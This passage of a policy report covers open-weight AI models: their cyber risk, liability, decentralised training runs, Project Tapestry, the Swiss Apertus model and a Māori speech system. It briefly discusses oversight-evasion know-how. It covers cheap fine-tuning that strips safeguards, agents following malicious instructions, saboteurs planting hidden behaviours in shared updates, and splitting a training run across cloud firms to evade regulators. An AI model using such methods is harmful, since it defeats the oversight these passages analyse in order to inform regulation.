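5. Software makers can defend themselves by delivering repairs as soon as they publish them. This is feasible for a browser but much harder for a hospital scanner.
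6. It is uncertain how many criminals would use the model this way, and whether another open model would have reached the same level soon afterwards.

The marginal risk is large, because the release gave anyone with $1,000 an ability that had mostly been limited to experts and registered customers. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to automated searches for software flaws and found little marginal risk. The same test gives a different result now because the models have changed.

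However, this test can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the release before, together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The joint British and American tests show steps of this kind. In a simulated 32-stage attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached stage 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached stage 17 a month later. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

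The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. That approach would catch the ten small steps, but a regulator using it alone would also condemn a model that adds nothing to what is already widely available. A regulator could keep the marginal test and compare each release both with the previous one and with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

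Any such test has to come before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they apply at the right points, because the developer loses control once the weights are public. Amodei proposes acting earlier, by limiting chip exports.

### Who answers for an altered model

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. A French company fine-tunes the model into an assistant for clinics and sells it, a cloud company runs it, and a clinic uses it. The assistant recommends ten times the right dose, and a patient suffers lasting harm.

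The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The patient would have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The French company is the obvious one to sue. Because it sold the finished product, it is liable for defects in the free components it built in, including errors that were already in the original weights.

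The Chinese developer's position is less clear. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university would probably qualify, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service might not. Courts have yet to decide such a case. Even without the exemption, the developer could argue that the French company's retraining caused the error.

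| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the weights | Liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, unless it supplied the model non-commercially | Depends on state law; can argue that a later change or a crime caused the harm |
| Company that alters the model | Liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial | The likeliest target of a lawsuit |
| Site or cloud that hosts it | Generally protected for storing files until it knows they are illegal | May be protected as a host of other people's content; largely untested |
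| User | Liable for carelessness under national law | Liable for carelessness under state law |

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of its paperwork, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that many, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

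People who alter a model have few duties under these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat somebody as the provider of a new general model only if the change took more than about a third of the original's training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that would be 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose somebody spends $5,000 on removing a model's safeguards and rents H100 chips at $2 an hour. That buys 2,500 hours, or

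2,500 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10²¹ calculations,

less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The guidelines measure the size of a change, and a small change can remove every safeguard.

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI models, though bills are before Congress. An injured patient would have to rely on state law, where courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide, including claims against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

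American manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that someone substantially altered their product in a way they couldn't have foreseen. This defence is harder for an open-weight developer to use, because it publishes its model so that people will alter it. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant still has to show that the defendant did something wrong.

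Neither EU nor American law does much for a bank that criminals attack with an altered model. The criminals are liable, but someone would have to find them. The EU directive covers injury and damage to private property and data, but not a bank's business losses. An American court might decide that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between the developer and the harm. Suing a developer in China would be difficult in any case. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would probably not help the bank either, because it covers a model's unintended actions, and the criminals would have intended the attack.

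The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, which would protect developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. This might persuade more American companies to publish their models. It would also leave victims with one fewer party to sue, unless the conditions included insurance or a compensation fund.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running open models are already responsible for controlling access, keeping records and watching for misuse. A hospital that downloads a model, for example, takes on work that a provider used to do.

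### Finding faults and repairing them

The signatories' best reply to safety concerns is that closed models also fail, and that outsiders can find the faults in open ones. They compare open weights to open-source software, which many people check and much of the internet runs on.

Open weights do let any outsider test a model for as long as they like, with its safeguards removed, and publish the results without the developer's permission. METR, by contrast, could publish only the internal evidence that Anthropic allowed. A developer also can't secretly weaken the answers of a downloaded copy, as Anthropic had planned to do with Fable 5.

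CNAS, or a source it drew on, found in this way that AI agents that run on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents that run on American models. A company can use that finding to choose a different model or to keep DeepSeek's models away from sensitive systems.

The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can often point to the faulty line, and everyone can install the same correction. A fault in a model is spread over billions of weights. Even if Alibaba retrained Qwen to remove a fault, the owners of the more than 100,000 models derived from it would each have to adapt the new version or repair their own. Many companies wouldn't know they were affected, because developers can rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

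Outsiders can also miss faults. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and the same is surely true of models from other countries. Openness makes a model easier to check, but this helps only if people check it before they rely on it and someone can fix the faults they find.

### Many owners and few makers

Open weights spread some kinds of learning very well. Thousands of organisations can each use their own staff's corrections to improve a model without asking the original developer.

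But they all start from the work of a few companies. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of general ability since 2023 has come from the United States, and the leading American models are mostly closed. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai make most of the popular open models. American companies offer alternatives, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection's Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the House committees think the United States lacks a competitor at the price and performance customers want.

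Wide use also strengthens the makers. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and open weights attract developers, whose improvements make the models more attractive to others. Alibaba doesn't see what the hospital's doctors type as the hospital learns to write better letters, but it can learn how to improve Qwen by studying the tools and altered models that people publish. It also gains customers for its paid services and engineers who know its systems.

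Some open-weight developers depend on closed ones in turn. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models, and federal investigators have accused major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to do it. Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October. If these work, the gap between open and closed models could widen again, which would affect everyone who builds on open weights.

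One test of the hospital's independence is what would happen if the makers stopped publishing new models. The hospital would keep its copy and everything the model had learned from its doctors, but the copy would fall further behind the best models. If open models were four months behind when publication stopped, and nobody else took over, the hospital's would be 16 months behind a year later. Fine-tuning could keep it up to date on the hospital's own work, but would add little to its general ability.

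The makers might well stop publishing their models' weights. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American developer could also stop, either for commercial reasons or because its next model was too dangerous to publish. Users who wanted to continue without the makers would have to train a new base model themselves, which would require far more chips than any one hospital has.

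## Training one model across many separate sites

A hospital that can't train a new base model alone might be able to share the work with others. Universities, hospitals, companies and private owners have many chips between them, and several groups have trained language models on machines that belong to different people and exchange data over the ordinary internet. Whether such a network could produce a frontier model depends on how much data the machines must exchange and how many chips their owners would contribute.

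### Why training usually happens in one place

In ordinary training, many machines hold copies of the same model. At every step, each machine processes a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The machines exchange their results, average them and apply the average, so all the copies are identical before the next step. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

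Each training step for a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces an update of 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If the calculations for a step take 4 seconds, the chips work for only 4 seconds out of every 164. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. Data centres avoid the delay with special cables that carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second.

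Ordinary training also needs every machine to finish every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but a network of volunteers, who may switch off their computers at any moment, would spend most of its time restarting.

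### Training alone and combining the changes

*Federated averaging*, which Google researchers introduced in 2016 for training on people's phones, greatly reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and only then do the sites average their weights, with more say for sites that have more data. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, adapts the idea to large language models. A round of training goes like this:

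1. All R sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for a set number of steps. Site r ends up with the weights θᵣ.
3. Each site calculates the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ and sends it to the others.
4. Every site then updates the shared weights by the average difference:

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R.

The number α determines how far the shared weights move. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and after a round it is 0.56 at the first site and 0.48 at the second. Subtracting each site's value from the starting value gives −0.06 and +0.02, which average −0.02. If α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.52, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo also carries part of each round's change over into the next, so the weights move further when several rounds change them in the same direction.

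If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps, the 160 seconds of sending averages 0.32 seconds per step. The chips then compute for 4 seconds out of every 4.32, or 93% of the time.

This saving makes training less efficient. After the first step, each site is improving a slightly different model, so the copies drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss is small with a few sites but grows as more are added. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that by simple extrapolation 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre. Researchers are reducing this loss. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the method that each site uses for its own steps, which helped most when there were many sites. The result stayed competitive with ordinary training at 15 billion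 weights.

Sites can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run that anyone could join. Each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, about 146 times less. The site kept whatever it had not sent and added most of it to its next update. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds.

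### The largest runs so far

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 on up to 14 sites it had approved. Nous Research also chose the participants for its Consilience model, while Covenant AI and Pluralis Research let strangers take part. The table compares these runs with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens = 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. The scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would get 25%.

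| Model | Who took part | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | Approved sites | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Nearly matched a centrally trained version |
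| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta alone | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 with a little over half the compute. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different text, and better text may account for much of the saving. Still, the result shows that a large model can be trained successfully over slow connections while participants come and go. Llama 2 was more than two and a half years old by then, however, so Covenant-72B was still far behind the leading models.

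Covenant's run was open to "anyone", but participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a machine with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars. The hospital with eight older H100s would not have qualified. DiLoCo and similar methods normally require each site to hold the whole model, which most people's computers can't do.

Pluralis's system, Agora, instead split the model into seven stages and gave each machine just one. Each batch of text passed through a machine at every stage, and the corrections travelled back the same way. Agora compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold and sent work around machines that had dropped out. Most of the contributors used consumer graphics cards. During the 40 days of training, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Agora processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have with the same compute.

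Volunteers can contribute most easily after the main training, when a model practises on tasks that a computer can check. A contributor then only has to run the model and send back its attempts, which are far smaller than an update to every weight. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights. Independent tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was no better than that original model, and possibly worse, though spreading the work across scattered machines may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, in one place.

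A project can also make its methods public without letting the public take part in training. In August 2026 the research organisation Open Athena began training a Marin model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. It is documenting the data, design and progress in public (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Outsiders can learn a great deal from this, but Open Athena decides what the model learns. Training on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, five times as many as Covenant-72B took.

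### Could volunteers reach the frontier?

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of a 2025 frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the early growth started from almost nothing and further growth depends on someone supplying the chips.

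Two earlier projects suggest what might be possible. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak in 2020. A hundred days at that speed would give

2.4 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ calculations,

over three times what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. That is a generous estimate, because protein simulations are easier to divide among home computers than training is. Bitcoin's network is much larger, with about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would have paid for a frontier run in 2025.

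Bitcoin miners contribute because they get paid, and a training network that relied on payment would have to earn money from the model. If it published the weights, anyone could run the model without paying. Pluralis wants to prevent this by never letting anybody have all of the weights, so that people would have to use the model through the network, which could charge them. A hospital that hadn't earned a share by contributing would still be renting the model, just as it rents one from a company. The arrangement depends on nobody collecting all the pieces. In the Agora run, Pluralis' own services saved copies of the model's stages, which suggests that the company could have assembled the whole model.

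If a network can't train frontier models, it could still aim for models somewhat behind them, which might be enough for the hospital. Covenant's run used about a twelfth of the estimated compute of Kimi K2.5, and a few years of slower growth could close that gap.

### The same methods inside one company

Large companies can use these methods too, without having to recruit anyone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across its own distant sites, and "decentralised" for training on a community's machines without a central coordinator. Despite its name, distributed training in this sense mostly helps the companies that would lead in a concentrated future.

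Developers' main motive for splitting training across sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts and might need 5,000 or more by 2030, which is hard to supply in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlined a 10,000-megawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expected developers to build a few enormous data centres first.

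*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over such connections. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. In simulations with frequent breakdowns, the chips did useful work 88% of the time instead of 27%, because a failure at one site no longer stopped the others.

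The method also lets Google combine old and new chips in one run and use spare capacity at any of its sites. A volunteer network gets the same benefits, but Google starts with far more chips, faster connections and a single owner who can settle disagreements. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Reducing communication between sites removes one obstacle for everybody, and the companies with the most compute may gain the most.

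### Project Tapestry

A group of known institutions might be easier to organise than thousands of strangers. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in the spring of 2026 to bring such a group together. Universities, companies and national computing centres would train a shared base model, and each could then make its own version to keep and control.

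Under the plan, participants can put some of their data into a common collection for training the base model. They keep sensitive data on their own machines, train on it there and send back only the changed weights. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes this as contribution from everywhere with technical integration at the centre. Whoever operates the centre would have a good deal of power because they merge the contributions, even though the alliance says that no single authority controls a training run.

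Yann LeCun, the project's chief science adviser and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a joint model could overtake the closed ones. In a panel discussion recorded in the Digital Watch Observatory's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026), he argued that regions could contribute cultural records that no company has, without handing them over. Another speaker said that less than 2% of the world's data represents sub-Saharan Africa, so there is probably much to gain in some languages. It's less clear that such records would help with programming or mathematics, where the leading developers have large amounts of compute and tasks that a computer can check. A physicist from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, said from the audience that the countries would still have to agree on how to work together.

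By December 2026 Tapestry had delivered experiments but no model that a hospital could use. On 1 September it reported that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and adapted shared models by exchanging only weights. It was frank about the difficulties:

- When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse.
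- The Indian site had faster machines and connections than the Australian one. It finished its data first, after merging only a couple of the Australian site's updates.
- If a site lost its connection, the others kept training on the last update they had.
- Training a model on texts from a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values, but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

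Earlier studies of DiLoCo had found that sites could train for hundreds of steps between exchanges with little loss, even on different kinds of data. Given the first result, institutions with unequal machines may have to exchange updates more often, which brings back some of the delay. The last result matters for the project's purpose. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. The training has achieved little if a model answers in a survey that adult children should care for their parents but gives a worried daughter the same advice as before.

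Project Tapestry's first base model, a small one, is due by the end of 2026. A frontier-scale attempt would come no earlier than the summer of 2027, and only if the project finds enough chips, data and money. According to the AI Alliance's technical website for the project, the work will begin from an existing open-weight model, so even this project will at first depend on an outside developer. Groups of participants are still working out how to make decisions and keep the data secure.

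A model's weights can reveal what it learned from. If a hospital trained on letters about a patient with a rare disease, someone who examined its update might recover details of the case. *Secure aggregation* can help by hiding each site's update and revealing only the total. In the earlier example, the first site could add a secret 7 to its −0.06 and the second could subtract the same 7 from its +0.02. The others would see 6.94 and −6.98, which still add up to −0.04 and average −0.02. But secure aggregation would also hide sabotage by a site, so a project that wants protection from sabotage as well as privacy needs further checks.

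### Sending questions to private data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software and has joined Tapestry for its next stage, proposes leaving much private data out of the weights. Its *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* describes AI systems that would send questions to many private collections, whose owners would decide what to answer, for whom and at what price.

Suppose a doctor wants to know which of two blood thinners causes fewer bleeds in patients with weak kidneys. An AI system could send the question to forty hospitals. Each would run the count on its own records and return only the totals for the system to combine, so the patients' records would stay at the hospital. A hospital could also refuse any later question it objected to. If it had instead helped to train a model, it could not easily remove what the model had learned from its records.

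OpenMined bases its case partly on economics. It argues that researchers and journalists will have little reason to discover things if a few large models absorb their work without payment. If they could sell answers and keep the underlying material, they could afford to continue. This would make Nadella's boundary around a company's know-how more flexible, because the owner could share a little of it on agreed terms.

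Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a hospital answers that 41 of its patients have HIV, and then that 40 do when one named man is left out, the two answers reveal that he has HIV. *Differential privacy* protects him by adding a small random number to each answer. The more questions a hospital allows, the larger the random numbers must be, and for a rare disease they may obscure the result.

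Some of the necessary software exists, including OpenMined's Syft, which lets owners set conditions for the use of their data. The proposal still lacks common standards, ways to judge who is trustworthy, and an agreed definition of a safe answer. OpenMined thinks the world will eventually adopt this arrangement, but a company that can get the data more cheaply in other ways has little reason to wait for it. The proposal would also spread control over knowledge more than the ability to train models, since somebody still has to build the model that queries the data.

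### Rules that depend on large data centres

Much of the thinking about how to regulate frontier AI assumes that inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Kryś and colleagues explain how spreading training across many sites could weaken that assumption.

A developer could hide a large training run by dividing it among cloud companies. Suppose it plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and rents equal shares of the computing from ten companies. Each company sees a customer using 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold. The law still applies to the whole run, but nobody may notice that the ten shares belong together. In ordinary training, constant traffic between the sites would reveal the connection. But INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the pattern less regular to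 avoid detection. Cloud companies could detect such a run by checking who their customers are and sharing that information with each other, which they don't routinely do.

Stopping a training run could also become harder. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it controlled the servers. A network with no centre would keep training even if some machines dropped out. Amodei wants evaluators inside each frontier developer, but such a network would have no company to put them in.

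The training runs of 2026 were easier to stop than a fully decentralised run would be. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and relied on a program called a validator to choose which updates to use. Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines to Agora. If a court had ordered Pluralis to close that service, no new machines could have replaced those that left, and the run would have shrunk. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training network had yet become fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that.

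These runs were also too small to worry most regulators. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation set as the EU's threshold. Rules on chip sales would also still work, because scattered training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* added "yet" to its title. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could pass the EU's threshold in under two months if training ran on it efficiently.

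Kryś and colleagues would judge decentralised training by its marginal risk, as with the release of open weights, and they don't conclude that governments should prevent it. They see benefits in spreading power and using private data safely. They also expect decentralised training to matter more if today's makers of open-weight models stop publishing them. The hospital would then badly need a network that kept producing models, but the same network would be a new problem for a regulator who had hoped that dangerous abilities would stay with a few companies.

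### Who answers for a model with thousands of trainers

Suppose 5,000 people lend their computers to a training run, and a hospital uses the finished model to draft discharge letters. A letter leaves out a patient's blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke. Suing the 5,000 people would make little sense, because each supplied a tiny part of the calculations, and none chose the training text or could have foreseen the error.

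The people who control a training run should be responsible for it, and in the runs so far a few people had most of the control. Covenant AI chose the model's design and training text, and changed the training settings when progress slowed. Its validator tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and about 17 of those updates were used. The organiser of such a run can reasonably be expected to test the model, publish its known faults and name someone to handle complaints. A contributor should be liable only for deliberate harm.

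Deliberate harm might be hard to trace. A saboteur could send updates that improve the model's predictions but also teach it a hidden behavior, which a test of predictions would miss. Covenant's records list participants by identifiers that can change hands, so the researchers could say only that at least 70 took part. Even if they knew everyone's real name, they would struggle to show which of thousands of merged updates had caused a particular mistake.

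If a network had no organiser, the patient could still sue a careless hospital or a company that sold a product based on the model, as with any open-weight model. But nobody would have a duty to fix the model for future patients, because the people who trained it would no longer be working on it.

A consortium like Tapestry can settle these matters in advance, because its members are institutions that can sign a contract. They could agree who tests each version of the model, who can withdraw it, who keeps enough compute in reserve to retrain it, and how much each member pays into a fund for people the model harms.

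## A Swiss national model and a Māori speech system

Switzerland has already done on its own part of what Project Tapestry plans to do jointly. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) to train a language model called Apertus, which they released in September 2025. They wanted a general model that anyone could inspect and use. In the far north of New Zealand, a radio station called Te Hiku Media has built a system that transcribes spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language. The station wanted a tool that worked well for its own community, and it wanted to keep control of the recordings used to build it.

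### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The later training, which teaches a model to answer questions, covered only 149 languages, so Apertus may not be able to hold a conversation in the rest.

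Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations and about 6 million hours of chip time on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS provided over 10 million chip-hours for this and more specialised models, and the board that supervises the federal universities provided money. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the main run would have cost about $12 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts, while a new frontier model costs billions.

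Unlike most developers of open-weight models, the Swiss team also published its training code, its tests, copies of the model saved during training, and the scripts that prepare the training data. A hospital that found a recurring error could therefore search the training text for the cause.

The table compares the 70-billion-weight Apertus with two older models: OLMo 2, an equally open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. All the scores come from the Apertus team's own tests.

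| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6% | 77.9% | 87.5% |
| General knowledge in many languages | 62.7% | 61.3% | 77.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6% | 88.2% | 94.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8% | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2% | 62.2% | 74.3% |

Llama did better even on questions about Switzerland, but Apertus was ahead in Romansh, the smallest of the country's four official languages. Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 for translating standard written Romansh into German, on a scale that measures overlap with a human translation. Both were much worse at writing Romansh than at reading it.

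A shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain the weak scores. Apertus used slightly more computation than Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, a far stronger Chinese model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the rival models had been trained on tasks that a computer can check, which improves their mathematics and programming, and that Apertus had not yet had this training.

### What public ownership changed

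The Swiss team was unusually strict about its training text. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to collect. The team followed the instructions that sites gave in January 2025, even for copies collected in earlier years. If a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, the team also left out its pages from 2019. It filtered out personal information and toxic text as well.

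To stop Apertus from reciting its training text, the team used the *Goldfish* method. Normally the training program calculates an error for every token, but with this method it skips some tokens, and it skips the same ones whenever the same passage appears. The model never learns those tokens, so if it starts to recite the passage, it has to guess them and soon departs from the original. Apertus showed no sign of memorising test passages that it had seen up to 128 times.

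The method fails when slightly different copies of a text circulate, because a changed line break can change which tokens the program skips. Out of 10,672 test passages, Apertus could largely reproduce 22, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. This is a minor problem for literature, but a hospital that trained a model on several edited versions of the same patient's letter would have to guard against the model reproducing it.

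Outsiders can check all of this and report bad answers through a public system. But researchers made the decisions, and Swiss citizens had no direct vote on them. Although Apertus is publicly owned, it still needs further work before it is safe to use. The team decided not to train it to resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can undo such training, and left that protection to whoever runs the model. The team also advises users to adapt and test Apertus extensively before using it. A Swiss hospital using Apertus would therefore have much the same responsibilities as one using a Chinese open-weight model, though it would know far more about the model.

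Public ownership also didn't remove the dependence on foreign technology. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, and the team built its training code on Nvidia's software. During training, the chips' memory kept filling up with leftover files. CSCS found a workaround, but a full fix required an updated driver, the software that controls the chips. The US government couldn't switch off Apertus as it did Fable 5, because Apertus's weights are already public, but it could delay a successor by restricting chip sales.

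### Apertus after a year

Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation may download a model many times and never rely on it. Some early users had called the model "unusable". Ibrahim found it was catching up with its rivals but still weak at important tasks.

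The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* mentions a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, and 16 small models released in June 2026. Version 1.5 followed in late July and also accepts images and sound, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports a clear improvement in translation into Romansh and says the language's umbrella organisation credits its own translation system with contributing to it.

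The project has also started to get feedback from users, which large providers have in abundance. In September, the Swiss company Proton agreed to pass on feedback that users of its AI assistant, Lumo, choose to give (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). These volunteers will probably supply much less feedback than a provider with a billion users collects, but they will have agreed to share it.

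Defenders of the project think ChatGPT is the wrong standard to judge it by. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), argues that Apertus gives students a rare chance to work on a modern model and gives companies a base to adapt. The benefit to students is real even if nobody uses the model, because skilled people are part of learning capacity. The benefit to companies depends on the model's quality, since they can adapt Qwen just as easily and may get better results.

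### How Te Hiku Media built its speech system

Te Hiku Media belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) of the Far North, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. The station has recorded its broadcasts since 1990, and The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* puts the archive at around 1,000 hours of te reo speakers. Te Hiku also asked people to record additional clips. Everyone whose speech it uses has consented and keeps ownership of their contribution.

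Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it can enter the training data, and they choose recordings to suit the system's purpose. Transcribing everyday speech requires recordings of men and women of different ages and tribes, including people who learned the language as adults, while teaching pronunciation requires recordings of native speakers whom learners would want to imitate.

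The usual measure of such a system is its *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the team adopted a newer design. In a 1,000-word interview, that means about 100 errors instead of 270. Other accounts put the system's accuracy at 92%, which would be an error rate of 8% if they measured it in the same way.

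A lower error rate doesn't always mean a better system. One version of the system lost text whenever a second person started speaking. The team joined recordings of different speakers to create more training examples, which mostly solved the problem and reduced the error rate. But the language specialists then noticed two new faults.

The system had begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can start a sentence. The specialists were willing to accept this for the time being because either word was grammatical in those sentences. The system also made mistakes with northern speech. Many native speakers in the north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say "hakarongo" but write *whakarongo*, "to listen". Earlier versions had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

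The specialists would not let the new version be used. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the system to write every *h* sound as an *h*. The team added about 90 hours of Māori speech with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between the two languages. This fixed the spelling, and the error rate fell again.

Te Hiku didn't release the faulty version because the people who noticed the mistake belonged to the team and had the authority to stop the release. They noticed it through the kind of local knowledge that Thinking Machines has in mind. A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released that version.

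### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription tool takes its name from the Māori word for guardianship. Under the licence, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the system. The Spinoff reports that the licence also forbids using Te Hiku's tools for discrimination or surveillance. RNZ lists conditions for one set of recordings, including a ban on rebroadcasting or reusing them in any way the parties have not agreed to.

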